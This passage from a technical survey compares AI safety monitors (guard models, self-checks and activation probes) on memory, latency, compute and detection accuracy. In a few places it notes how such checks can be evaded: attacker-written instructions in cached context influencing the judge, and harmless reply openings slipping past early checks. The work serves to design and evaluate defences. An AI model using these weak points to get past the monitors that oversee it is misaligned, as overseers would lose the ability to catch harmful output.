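To recover lost accuracy, the researchers trained the compressed guard to match the logits of an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard, which raised F1 by 1.3 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. In English, the compressed guard did slightly better than the uncompressed 1-billion-parameter version, with an F1 of 90.4% against 89.9% and a false positive rate of 8.4% against 9.0%. The 8-billion-parameter guard was clearly better than both, with an F1 of 93.9%.

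Compression hurt the guard's performance more in languages other than English. The false positive rate rose in six of the eight tested and stayed the same in two. In French it rose from 1.2% to 7.2%, and in German from 6.0% to 13.5%. A phone maker that relied on the English results would underestimate how often the guard blocks harmless text in other languages.

Quantisation shrinks the main model as well as the guard, so it doesn't necessarily change the comparison between self-checking and using a separate guard. If an operator stores an 8-billion-parameter main model and a guard of the same size at 4 bits per parameter, each takes about 4 GB, and the guard still doubles the memory needed for weights.

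### One guard for many models

Because a separate guard needs only the text it checks, one copy can serve many main models. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* describes guards running as a standalone service that filters every request. The guard's share of the extra memory is then

extra share = guard weights / (main-model copies per guard × weights of one main model).

| Main-model copies per guard | 8B main model, 8B guard | 70B main model, 8B guard | 8B main model, 440 MB guard |
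|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 11.4% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 25% | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.03% |

If 1% counts as negligible, an 8-billion-parameter guard adds a negligible amount of memory when about 12 copies of the large main model, or 100 copies of the small one, share it. For the 440 MB guard, three copies of the small model are enough. One guard can also serve different models. A company that runs one copy each of ten different 8-billion-parameter models could protect them all with one 8-billion-parameter guard, which would add 10% to the memory used for weights.

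Sharing one guard among several copies of the main model helps only while the guard can keep up with their traffic. A 70-billion-parameter main model needs about nine times as much computation per token as the guard. At 16 bits, it also needs at least two 80 GB GPUs, while the guard needs one. If all the GPUs work equally efficiently and the guard reads each token once, it can keep up with roughly four copies of the main model, adding 2.9% to the memory needed for their weights. The guard may be able to serve more copies, because a GPU usually works less efficiently when it writes one token at a time than when it reads text in parallel.

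When both models have 8 billion parameters, the same estimate gives only one copy of the main model per guard. Sharing a guard can then save memory only because reading text is more efficient than generating it, or because the main models are idle part of the time. The case for sharing is therefore strongest when the main model is large, but the guard then takes up only a small part of the total memory anyway.

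### Phones and single GPUs

The memory argument for self-checks is strongest when one device has to hold everything. On a 48 GB GPU, the size Zhang and colleagues used, an 8-billion-parameter main model leaves 32 GB free, enough cache for 59 simultaneous conversations of 4,096 tokens. Adding an 8-billion-parameter guard leaves 16 GB, enough for only 29, before counting the guard's own cache. On a 24 GB card, the two models don't fit together at 16 bits per parameter. Even with 48 GB, Zhang and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried to protect Vicuna 13B with WildGuard or GuardReasoner.

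Phones have even less memory, and Fedorov and colleagues warn that the operating system may slow down an app that claims a large block of it. Sharing a guard over the internet would save memory, but the user's text would have to leave the phone. A small guard on the phone avoids sending the text elsewhere but still takes up a noticeable amount of memory. Llama 3.2 3B takes about 1.6 GB at 4 bits, so a 440 MB guard adds 27%.

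On a phone, a self-check doesn't always use much less memory than a separate guard. Llama 3.2 3B needs 112 KiB of cache per token, so a second call that processes a 4,096-token conversation again would temporarily take another 0.47 GB, slightly more than the small guard's weights. The guard also needs a cache, but its 12 narrow layers would use only about 0.1 GB for the same text. For long conversations, a self-check has a clear advantage only if it reuses the existing cache or reads the model's activations. For short ones, it uses much less memory than the guard even if it processes the text again.

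In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker Qualcomm tried to get the benefit of a guard without keeping it on the phone. They trained about 100 vectors, called soft prompts, which the software places before the user's prompt. The vectors were trained to make the main model imitate a main model and guard together, which give the original reply if the guard classifies it as safe and a fixed refusal otherwise. The researchers report that soft prompts add less than 1% to memory use, whereas a separate guard doubles it. The doubling applies when the two models are about the same size. Their guard had 1 billion parameters and their main models had 1 to 3 billion, so the guard would add much less than 100% to the largest. Soft prompts make the main model more likely to refuse but don't produce a verdict, so the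 operator has no score to adjust and no second check if a jailbreak overcomes the refusal.

Newer phones can run larger guards. In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) built guards with 1.6 to 2 billion parameters for AI agents that operate phone apps. They quantised the guard to 4 bits, so its weights should take about 0.8 to 1 GB, and ran it on a Snapdragon 8 Elite, a recent phone chip. The guard receives at most three earlier steps, which keeps the context and the cache small. It keeps older information in a short written record of what the user has authorised and what the agent has done. In one test, however, the guard protected a 27-billion-parameter agent, whose weights would take about 13.5 GB even at 4 bits. Most phones couldn't hold both, so an agent of that size would normally run on a server while the guard stays on the phone.

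## How much delay and computation does each arrangement add?

A check that needs little memory can still be slow, and one that adds no visible delay can still use a lot of computation. Delay depends mainly on when the check runs and how much text it has to generate, while computation depends on the size of the checking model and the number of tokens it processes.

### The delay formula

For a system with a separate guard on each side of the main model, Khatri and colleagues give the total delay as

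total delay = prompt filter + main model + reply filter + 2 × network trip.

Each stage waits for the one before it, so their delays add up. If the filters run as external services, each filter also adds the delay of a network trip.

Users of a streaming product care more about how soon the first words appear. Suppose the main model takes 0.2 seconds to read a prompt and 10 seconds to write the reply, while each filter takes 0.07 seconds and each network trip takes 0.01 seconds.

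| Arrangement | First words appear after | Reply is complete after |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.20 s | 10.20 s |
| Prompt filter before the main model | 0.28 s | 10.28 s |
| Prompt filter alongside the main model | 0.20 s | 10.20 s |
| Filter on the finished reply | 10.28 s | 10.28 s |
| Both filters, one after the other | 10.36 s | 10.36 s |
| Check inside the main model that slows it by 2% | 0.20 s | 10.40 s |

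Running two filters in sequence adds less than 2% to the total response time, but the user waits about 50 times as long for the first words because the operator has to hold the reply back until it is complete. A faster reply filter would barely shorten that wait.

The prompt filter's term disappears if the filter runs while the main model is reading the prompt and finishes first. A check on the growing text removes the wait for the finished reply and leaves only the time needed to check the latest piece. A check inside the main model also removes both network trips. For that case Khatri and colleagues replace the sum with

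total delay = max(main model, probe).

Their probe ran in under 1 millisecond, while the main model typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds to generate its output. The formula slightly underestimates the delay, because a probe can't start until the main model has computed the activations it reads. But adding the full millisecond to a 50-millisecond generation would lengthen it by only 2%.

Running the prompt filter in parallel is riskier when the main model can take actions, because an agent might send an email or move money before the filter finishes. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that Uber uses for its customer-facing agents. The guard has to approve each request before the agent starts and each response before the user receives it, so both checks add to the delay.

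### Counting operations

A common rule of thumb puts the computation for each token at two operations per parameter, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The table applies this rule to a check on 1,000 tokens of text, leaving out any fixed instructions:

| Check | 8B main model | 70B main model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate 8B guard | 16 trillion | 16 trillion |
| Second call that rereads the text | 16 trillion | 140 trillion |
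| 30-token question after text already in the KV cache | 0.5 trillion | 4.2 trillion |
| Linear probe on every token | 8 million | 16 million |

The 70-billion-parameter model needs about nine times as much computation as the guard if it rereads the text, but only about a quarter as much if it uses the cache and processes just the 30-token question. This advantage shrinks for shorter texts, because the guard has less to process while the question stays the same length. Below about 260 tokens, the guard needs less computation.

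The rule needs two adjustments. First, it leaves out the work of comparing each new token with all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, this extra work is about 2% of the rule's estimate after 1,000 tokens and almost twice the estimate after 100,000. A short question at the end of a very long conversation therefore takes more computation than the table shows, though still far less than rereading the whole conversation.

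Second, the computation a mixture-of-experts model needs for each token depends on the parameters it uses for that token, not on its total. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B has 122 billion parameters but uses only about 10 billion per token. Rereading a text therefore takes it only 25% more computation than a guard model that uses all 8 billion of its parameters, so the nine-to-one comparison doesn't apply to many large models.

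The number of operations also doesn't translate directly into time. Decoding takes more time per token than prefill, because the GPU has to fetch the weights from memory again at each step. A check that uses a single logit can be much faster than one that generates a sentence, even if both process the same text.

### What the KV cache can save

Reusing cached text in this way is called prefix caching. The work it saves depends on the order of the input. If the safety question follows the conversation, the main model only has to process the question. Yang and colleagues' Prefix Probing appends short openings in this way, and they note that the extra work grows with the length of the addition and hardly depends on the length of the prompt. The widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang already support prefix caching.

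If the instructions come first, as in SelfGrader, the software can compute their cache once and share it among all users, but it still has to process each user's text again. This arrangement helps most when the instructions are long and the prompts are short.

A separate guard can benefit from its own cache too, especially when it checks a reply repeatedly. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply checked every 50 tokens, a guard that starts again at each check reads 12,750 tokens in total. If it keeps its cache, it reads 1,500, plus a few tokens for each verdict.

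Putting the question after the cached conversation makes the check less secure, because the operator can't remove or rearrange any of the earlier text without losing the cache. The model therefore reads everything the attacker wrote, including instructions meant to influence its judgment, before it reaches the operator's question. The cached keys and values also come from a pass in which the model was preparing to answer the request. A fresh call lets the operator submit the reply alone, as *LLM Self Defense* did, or put the judging instruction before the user's text, but the model must then process the whole input from scratch.

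### SelfDefend: checking while the model answers

*SelfDefend* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the delay by running two instances of a model at once. The first instance answers the user's prompt, but the software holds back its output. The second receives the same prompt inside an instruction to look for harmful content. If the second instance writes "No", the software releases the answer. Otherwise, the user gets a refusal that names the harmful part.

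The instruction has two versions. In the direct version, the model copies out any part of the prompt that might violate its safety policies. In the intent version, it summarises what the user really wants and then judges the summary. For a harmless prompt, the model needs to write only the word "No" in the direct version, but in the intent version it has to write the summary first.

In the SelfDefend study, extra delay is the total time with SelfDefend minus the time the main model needs alone. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each checked their own prompts, more than 95% of ordinary prompts had no extra delay in three of the four combinations of model and instruction. For GPT-3.5 with the intent version of the instruction, the figure was about 80%. These results don't show how much later the first words appear. A one-second check adds nothing to the total time for a five-second answer, but it can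 still delay the start of a streamed answer.

Attack prompts took longer to check. The extra delay averaged 0.06 seconds when GPT-3.5 checked its own prompts and 0.35 seconds when GPT-4 did. GPT-4 already refused most of the attacks, and a short refusal leaves the check little time to finish without adding delay. The check also has to write more when it finds something harmful. Delay matters much less for attacks than for ordinary questions.

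Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to do the checking, so this version uses a separate guard model, despite the name SelfDefend. On an H800 GPU, it added an average of at most about 0.01 seconds to ordinary prompts. Across ten kinds of attack and one set of ordinary prompts, the mean extra delay was 0.032 seconds with the direct instruction and 0.077 seconds with the intent instruction. The first three versions of Llama Guard added between 0.256 and 0.510 seconds.

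Much of that advantage comes from scheduling, since the main model had to wait for Llama Guard but not for SelfDefend. An operator could also run Llama Guard's prompt check in parallel with the main model. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) did this in a system that processes encrypted text, and Llama Guard added no delay because it finished before the main model completed its 200-token reply. But when Llama Guard ran separately, it still occupied a second GPU and about 140 GiB of memory.

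Running the check in parallel also wastes some computation, because the main model starts answering prompts that the check then blocks. If only one request in a thousand is harmful, this waste is small. The second instance adds more computation because it has to read every prompt.

### How fast is SelfGrader?

SelfGrader's large saving over Llama Guard was in memory, with no corresponding gain in speed. Zhang and colleagues measured these delays, in seconds, on A6000 GPUs:

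| Check | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3.5 9B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfGrader | 0.77 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 0.74 |
| Llama Guard on prompts | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Llama Guard on replies | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| SelfDefend, direct | 1.73 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| SelfDefend, intent | 5.35 | 2.02 | 1.99 | 2.14 |
| GuardReasoner on prompts | 11.90 | Not available | Not available | Not available |
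| Prompt Guard | 10.28 | 8.48 | 7.77 | 15.11 |

The columns show which main model each check protected. In the main experiment, which used Llama 3, SelfGrader was slightly slower than Llama Guard's prompt check and slightly faster than its reply check. With the other three models, SelfGrader took 1.5 to 3.7 times as long as the prompt check.

Those three columns are probably a better guide than the first, which comes from the experiment in which several separate guards used unexpectedly large amounts of memory and were also unusually slow. Llama Guard is the same model whichever main model it protects, yet its prompt check took almost twice as long with Llama 3 as with Qwen2.5. WildGuard took 4.77 seconds with Llama 3 and about 1 second with the two Qwen models.

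SelfGrader reads the logits for a single token in each of its two grading calls, so it probably spends most of its time processing the instructions and sample questions. These are the same for every user, so an operator could probably make the check much faster by keeping them in a shared cache.

The SelfDefend times are very different from the 0.032 and 0.077 seconds that Wang and colleagues reported, which count only the time the check runs after the main model has finished. Zhang and colleagues appear to time the check on its own, on slower GPUs. The intent version took two and a half to three times as long as the direct version, which fits the extra text it has to write. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, took about 12 seconds.

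Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, added only about 1 GB of memory, so it should need less than a tenth of Llama Guard's computation per token. But its measured delay was 14 to 31 times as long, which is hard to believe. The delay may be due to how the software ran it, and the figure is poor evidence about small guards in general.

### Current guard models

A guard that gives only a verdict can now be much faster than in those tests. *RealGuard* reports average times of 29, 50 and 68 milliseconds for direct classification by guards with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The largest has eight times as many parameters as the smallest but takes only 2.3 times as long. All three write about 15 tokens per verdict, so a shorter output format might reduce the delay further.

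Reasoning before giving a verdict makes a guard much slower. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes a guard called ARBITER, which writes one argument that the text is safe and another that it is unsafe, then weighs them. On one H100 GPU, ARBITER took 0.664 seconds per example, compared with 0.067 seconds for a guard without reasoning. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which unrestricted reasoning increased a guard's delay by 171%, but reasoning limited to one sentence increased it by only 35%.

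At Uber, Pal and colleagues wanted 90% of checks to finish within 100 milliseconds. Models behind the APIs of OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't meet that limit consistently because of network and serving delays, so the team compared models on its own hardware:

| Guard | Median delay | Ordinary requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 81 ms | 49–67% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 95 ms | 99–100% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 150 ms | 96–99% |
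| Qwen2.5 7B | 168 ms | 77–84% |
| Qwen3 8B | 170 ms | 85–93% |

The fastest model blocked at least a third of legitimate requests. Uber chose Qwen3 30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. It was faster than the 8-billion-parameter model but needed more memory. The median delay of 95 milliseconds is close to the limit that 90% of requests must meet, although the paper reports that the deployed system stays within its latency budget. Checking both before and after the agent runs would typically add roughly 190 milliseconds.

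Delay measured on an idle machine can be a poor guide to delay in a busy service, where requests wait for one another. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* timed each guard on 450 prompts, one at a time. The guards ran on powerful B200-class GPUs and the timing excluded the network, except for OpenAI's moderation service, which the testers had to reach over the internet. These conditions suit a comparison of model speeds but leave out the time requests spend waiting. The comparison was produced in partnership with NVIDIA and included NVIDIA's own guard models, though Artificial Analysis describes its analysis as independent.

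*GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports that its small guard handled 193.6 requests per second on one A100 GPU under load. The median delay was 480 milliseconds, and 1% of requests took longer than 900 milliseconds. Multiplying the rate by the median delay suggests that about 93 requests were in progress at any moment. The software collected requests into batches of up to 64, which lets the GPU handle more requests per second but makes each one wait. A small guard can therefore have a longer delay on a busy server than an 8-billion-parameter guard has on an idle one.

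When NVIDIA added several guards to a system, the first increased the average delay by about half a second, and later ones added very little. Half a second is many times longer than the verdict times in *RealGuard*, so the guard's own computation may account for only part of the delay. The system's output fell by 13%, from 112.9 to 98.7 tokens per second, as NVIDIA added more guards.

### The cost of checking every token

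A check inside the main model slightly delays each token, and these delays can add up over a long reply. *ADTGuard* adds about 2.3 milliseconds per token on Qwen3 8B, or 1.15 seconds over a 500-token reply. A single call to a separate guard after the reply could take less than a tenth of that time. But the per-token check lets the user start reading immediately, and most people read more slowly than the model writes.

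The method's small neural network may account for only part of the 2.3 milliseconds. The measurement also includes copying each token and risk decision from the GPU to the CPU. *PGuard* identifies this kind of synchronisation as an important source of delay, because the GPU may have to wait before starting its next operation.

PGuard reduces its overhead in three ways. It updates the running summary of the text at every token but computes a risk score only at every tenth, so a score arrives at most nine tokens late. It combines the calculations for nine safety tasks, which reduces eighteen matrix multiplications to two. It also transfers the scores while the GPU continues with other work. In the version that uses moving averages, these changes reduced the loss of output from about 5% to 1.5–2%.

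Tests of PGuard used three main models with 9 to 122 billion parameters, with eight requests running at once. Prompts had 2,048 to 8,192 tokens and replies had 512. Across all versions, PGuard increased the time to the first token by at most 3.56% and the time for each later token by at most 3.07%. Each test alternated with runs of the same model without PGuard, which makes these small differences more credible than a comparison between separate setups.

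Stopping harmful replies early recovers some of the computation. PGuard flagged 86% of the unsafe replies it detected within the first tenth of their length. The overall saving is small when nearly all traffic is harmless.

### The effect on other users

A self-check runs on the same hardware that answers users. When a GPU has spare capacity, the check may delay only the request it examines. When the GPU is busy, the check takes capacity from other users' replies, and the operator has to accept longer queues or buy more hardware.

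Consider an exchange with a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply from a 70-billion-parameter model. By the two-operations rule, producing it takes about 210 trillion operations. The extra work for one check of the whole exchange is:

| Check | Extra operations | Increase | Where the work happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second call that rereads the exchange | 210 trillion | 100% | Main model's hardware |
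| 30-token question after the cached exchange | 4.2 trillion | 2% | Main model's hardware |
| Separate 8B guard | 24 trillion | 11% | Can be other hardware |

The second call would use a large share of the system's capacity, but it wouldn't halve the number of users the system can serve, because reading 1,500 tokens in parallel takes much less time than writing 500. SelfGrader needs little extra memory, but it would add two long readings to every request.

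A separate guard avoids this competition only if it has its own hardware. *PGuard* compares how much computation different checks add to that of the main model on a fully loaded GPU. A separate large guard model on the same GPU added up to 170%, one version of PGuard added 3.6%, and earlier checks based on the main model's internal computation added between 4% and 18%.

A guard on separate hardware can also become a bottleneck. ARBITER processed 1.5 examples per second on its H100, compared with 15 for the guard without reasoning. At those rates, a service with 150 requests per second would need about 100 GPUs for the reasoning guard and 10 for the simpler one. Larger batches could reduce both numbers, but an operator who needs reasoning will usually want to use it only on the small share of requests that a faster check has flagged.

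## Which finds more harmful content on the same test data?

A probe takes almost no compute to run, but the saving is worthwhile only if the probe finds about as much harmful content as a guard model does. In direct comparisons, probes usually do about as well as guards, or better, when the test data resemble the probes' training data, but they tend to do worse on unfamiliar data. The result also depends heavily on whether the researchers trained the guard for the test.

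### A trained probe against a guard as released

In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained several probes to recognise harmful prompts from the activations of Gemma 3 27B. Their data came from WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train and test the guard model WildGuard. The dataset has about 87,000 training examples and 1,700 test examples, and many of its prompts are adversarial. Each probe received the activations from one layer, averaged over all the tokens in the prompt. That layer has 5,376 activations per token, so a linear probe needs 5,377 weights, including the constant.

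| Check | Weights | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 5,377 | 86.9% |
| Polynomial probe | 1.4 million | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked directly | Not public | 86.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, asked directly | Not public | 83.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8.0 billion | 76.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 2.6 billion | 69.9% |

The polynomial probe adds terms for combinations of activations to the weighted sum, and it can skip the later terms when the earlier ones already give a clear result.

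Llama Guard has about 1.5 million times as many weights as the linear probe, yet it scored ten points lower. But the comparison favours the probe, which learned WildGuardMix's definition of harm from 87,000 examples, while Llama Guard used a list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Where the two definitions differ, Llama Guard's answer is marked wrong. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that the external models were not tuned for this kind of data and describe the experiment as preliminary.

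The linear probe had a similar problem on other datasets. On ToxicChat, only 33% of the prompts it flagged were labelled toxic. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, it flagged 33% of the harmless texts. The researchers mainly blame differences in labelling. They cite prompts that were labelled harmless but flagged by the more complex probes, such as a request for bikini wallpapers and one for a love story in which the girl dies. They consider these flags reasonable, but many operators would call them false alarms.

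The result also depends on which guard model is tested. Qwen3Guard 8B scored 89.7% on the WildGuardMix test set in Yang and colleagues' comparison, higher than any of the probes here. The ten-point gap therefore reflects Llama Guard 3's performance on this dataset more than the performance of guard models in general.

### Training the guard on the same data

A fairer test trains both kinds of check on the same examples, as Anthropic's 2025 study did. *D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also did this, with the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 as the guard model. Its main models were diffusion language models, which fill in a masked reply over a series of steps, so the results may not fully apply to models that write one token at a time.

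One monitor runs a linear probe at every step and counts how often the score falls close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. The probe makes more mistakes on prompts with many such scores, so the monitor passes those prompts to a larger probe, which reads only the stretch of steps that contains the uncertain scores. On familiar data, the monitor uses an average of at most 0.55 million weights per prompt. The guard model has 1.12 billion, over 2,000 times as many.

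The researchers fine-tuned the guard with a LoRA adapter on the monitor's training data. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe prompts. The monitor's results are for LLaDA 8B Instruct, and each range covers two versions of its larger probe.

| Training data | Test data | Llama Guard as released | Llama Guard fine-tuned | D²-Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 78.8% | 89.9% | 89.3–89.5% |
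| ToxicChat | ToxicChat | 60.7% | 90.4% | 90.1–90.3% |
| WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | 60.7% | 80.4% | 73.2–75.3% |
| WildGuardMix | OpenAI moderation | 73.6% | 74.5% | 68.9–70.5% |

As released, the guard scored almost 11 points below the monitor on WildGuardMix and 30 points below it on ToxicChat. Fine-tuning removed both gaps and cut the guard's false positive rate on ToxicChat from 15.2% to 1.2%. The difference in training data could therefore explain the entire ten-point lead in *Beyond Linear Probes*, although the two studies used different sizes of Llama Guard.

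On the datasets that neither check had trained on, the fine-tuned guard scored 4 to 7 points higher than the monitor, even though the researchers had used part of each dataset to adjust the monitor's rule for when to use the larger probe. On OpenAI's dataset, even the released guard scored higher than the monitor. Fine-tuning didn't help the guard there, as its F1 barely changed and its false positive rate rose from 26.8% to 32.7%.

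The two checks also used different evidence. The guard read only the prompt, while the monitor read the main model's activations as it wrote the whole reply, during which it may already have started to refuse or comply.

#### Resetting the threshold

A guard can also score poorly because its default threshold doesn't suit the test. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) compared guards with a simple probe on Llama 3.2 1B. The test cases either followed or broke regulatory rules, such as limits on how long a company may keep personal data. Qwen3Guard 8B had an F1 of 0.158, compared with 0.897 for the probe.

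However, Qwen3Guard's AUROC was 0.908, so its scores separated the two kinds of case well. When the researchers reset its threshold using ten labelled pairs, its F1 rose to 0.804 without retraining, closing almost nine tenths of the gap. The same adjustment raised WildGuard's F1 from 0.124 to 0.715.

The probe also had an advantage because its training included cases from the same collection. When Sadhu and colleagues left that collection out of the training in a separate experiment, the probe's AUROC on it fell from 0.976 to 0.783. Qwen3Guard scored 0.908 without any training on the collection. If neither check has been trained on the new kind of data, the guard seems the better choice, though a probe on a model larger than 1 billion parameters might do better.

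### Checking replies as they grow

Most of those tests concern prompts, but Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, tested checks on replies that Qwen2.5 32B wrote to two kinds of jailbreak. They trained four probes on its activations and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as a separate guard on the same 20,000 labelled examples. They also tested the 4-billion-parameter streaming version of Qwen3Guard as released. The 20,000 examples came from a public dataset and included none of the test replies, so the probes didn't have the advantage from their training data that they had in the earlier comparisons.

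The first column of results below is for complete replies. For the other three, each check scored the text again after every 32 characters.

| Check | AUROC, complete reply | Harmful replies caught | Median position of first alarm | Safe replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 90.8% | 29.1% | 8.1% |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 61.8% | 25.7% | 14.5% |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 91.3% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
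| Attention probe | 0.965 | 82.4% | 15.4% | 4.7% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B | 0.995 | 57.5% | 15.8% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 0.996 | 94.8% | 3.4% | 5.8% |

The rolling probe is the simpler sliding-window design, with ordinary averages over 16 tokens.

On complete replies, the separate guards led slightly in AUROC and by much more at a practical threshold. With a target false positive rate of 1%, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 guard and the rolling probe both caught 92.8% of harmful replies, but the guard flagged about 1 of the 483 safe replies while the probe flagged about 33. The probe may have missed the target partly because the threshold came from only 51 safe replies. The comparison still holds because both caught the same share of harmful replies.

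The fine-tuned Qwen2.5 did much worse on partial replies. It missed over 40% of the harmful ones and raised the most false alarms, probably because it was trained only on complete replies. Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba trained for streaming, caught the most harmful replies and raised the earliest alarms. Training on partial text may therefore matter as much here as the choice between activations and a separate model.

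The rolling probe came close to Qwen3Guard's detection rate and flagged fewer safe replies, about 3 of 172 compared with 10. That difference is too small to show which check raises fewer false alarms, especially since the researchers set the streaming thresholds using only 28 safe replies. They also didn't mark where the harmful text began, so it is unclear whether an alarm 3.4% of the way through a reply came in time.

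Guan and colleagues estimate that Qwen3Guard needs about 760,000 times as much extra computation as the rolling probe. The two-operations rule gives a similar ratio, with about 8 billion operations per token for the guard and 10,000 for the probe. But the main model already needs about 64 billion, so the guard adds only around 12%. An operator might accept that increase, because the guard would catch three or four more of every hundred harmful replies in this test than the probe would.

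### What the reply adds to the prompt

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse a prompt check performs because it doesn't examine the reply. They gave 6,000 prompts to seven open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged whether each reply complied with a malicious request.

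More than half of the prompts were labelled "malicious" in their original datasets, but only 3.7% of the replies were harmful. For 509 prompts, at least one of the seven models gave a harmful reply. Exactly one model did so for 159 of these, and all seven did for only 18. A check based only on the prompt, with no information about which model will answer, can't distinguish these cases.

The prompt labels matched the reply labels for 50.5% of the pairs. This figure makes prompt checks look somewhat weaker than they are, because many of the "malicious" prompts were prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions and don't always ask for anything harmful.

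#### Measuring detection when harm is rare

The researchers tested five separate classifiers on 6,998 pairs of prompts and replies, of which about 249 (3.56%) were harmful. As in the earlier example of a day's traffic, harm this rare can make precision low even at modest false positive rates. The table assumes a check that catches 90% of the harmful pairs, or about 224:

| False positive rate | Harmless pairs flagged | Precision | Precision if half the pairs were harmful |
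|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67 | 77% | 99% |
| 5% | 337 | 40% | 95% |
| 10% | 675 | 25% | 90% |

AUROC hardly reflects this difference, but AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, drops sharply when false alarms outnumber correct ones.

A common way to calculate AUPRC is to sort all the pairs from the highest score to the lowest, record the precision at each harmful pair, and average the results. If a test has three harmful pairs and they rank first, second and fourth, the precisions are 1, 1 and 0.75, which gives an AUPRC of 0.92. Harmless pairs lower the result only when they rank above a harmful one, so thousands of them at the bottom have no effect. Random scores would give about 0.036 on the test set used here, but this baseline varies between datasets, so AUPRC values from different datasets aren't directly comparable.

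#### How much of the reply a check needs

The fine-tuned classifiers trained on prompts together with complete replies. For the prompt-only results, the researchers removed the reply at test time.

| Classifier | As released, with reply | Fine-tuned, prompt only | Fine-tuned, with reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.252 | 0.052 | 0.885 |
| LAYA | 0.099 | 0.510 | 0.706 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.615 | 0.379 | 0.685 |
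| DeBERTa detector | 0.076 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.357 | 0.459 | 0.646 |

Fine-tuning raised Llama Guard's AUPRC from 0.252 to 0.885. At the chosen threshold, it caught 88% of the harmful pairs with a precision of 75%, which implies a false positive rate of about 1.1%. The released version applied a different definition of harm, so its low score again reflects the training data more than the guard's design.

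Given only the prompt, the fine-tuned Llama Guard was barely better than chance. The prompt alone was still useful to the other four classifiers, but adding the reply raised their AUPRC by 0.19 to 0.31. These results may underestimate how well prompt checks can work, because Mishra and colleagues didn't train any classifier on prompts alone.

Much of the benefit of reading the reply came from its first part. Llama Guard's AUPRC was about 0.05 with no reply, 0.78 with the first 30% and 0.885 with all of it. With the first 30%, the five classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full-reply results. For four of them, most of the improvement came within the first 10%. Many replies presumably reveal in their opening words whether the model is refusing or complying. An attacker who knows about the check could ask for a harmless opening, but the study didn't test this.

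The researchers scored fixed portions of each reply and didn't run a system that stops replies. Checking each reply repeatedly would raise more false alarms, so the results probably overstate how well such a system would work at the same threshold.

A probe might need less of the reply than a text classifier does. Whether a prompt gets a harmful reply often depends on the model answering it, and a probe reads that model's activations, so it could detect signs that the model will comply before the first word appears. Testing this would require training a probe on Mishra and colleagues' reply labels, because the probes in *Beyond Linear Probes* were trained only to predict whether the prompt was harmful.

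### Do larger checks find more?

The number of weights is a poor guide to how well these checks performed. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, going from 5,377 weights to 1.4 million raised F1 by less than two points. Neither weight count includes the 27-billion-parameter main model, which did most of the interpreting of the prompt before the checks ran.

A larger main model helped a little in that study. With the best choice of layer, F1 was 84.3% on Llama 3.2 1B and 85.8% on Llama 3.1 8B. But in *D²-Monitor*, results on WildGuardMix were worst with the largest main model, which has 16 billion parameters. F1 was at most 83.5% with that model, compared with 88.2% to 89.5% with the three 8-billion-parameter models. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger model's shorter activation vectors may be the reason.

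Size also explains little about how well the separate guards find harmful content. After fine-tuning, the 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2 came within 0.04 of the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard's AUPRC, and their confidence intervals overlapped. Llama Guard did far better than WildGuard with only slightly more parameters. In Guan and colleagues' test, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard matched the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on complete replies and clearly beat it on partial ones.

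The fine-tuned Llama Guard beat D²-Monitor on unfamiliar data. Extra weights may matter more there, but the guard's advantage could also come from Meta's earlier training of it on other safety data. Researchers could separate the two effects by fine-tuning an ordinary 1-billion-parameter language model on the same prompts and checking whether it does as well on new datasets.

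## Does an attack that fools the model also fool its own check?

A check adds protection only when it catches attacks that the main model fails to refuse. In a self-check, the same weights produce both the answer and the verdict, so an attack that corrupts one may corrupt the other. A separate guard has different weights, but it can still fail on the same attacks.

### What overlapping failures cost

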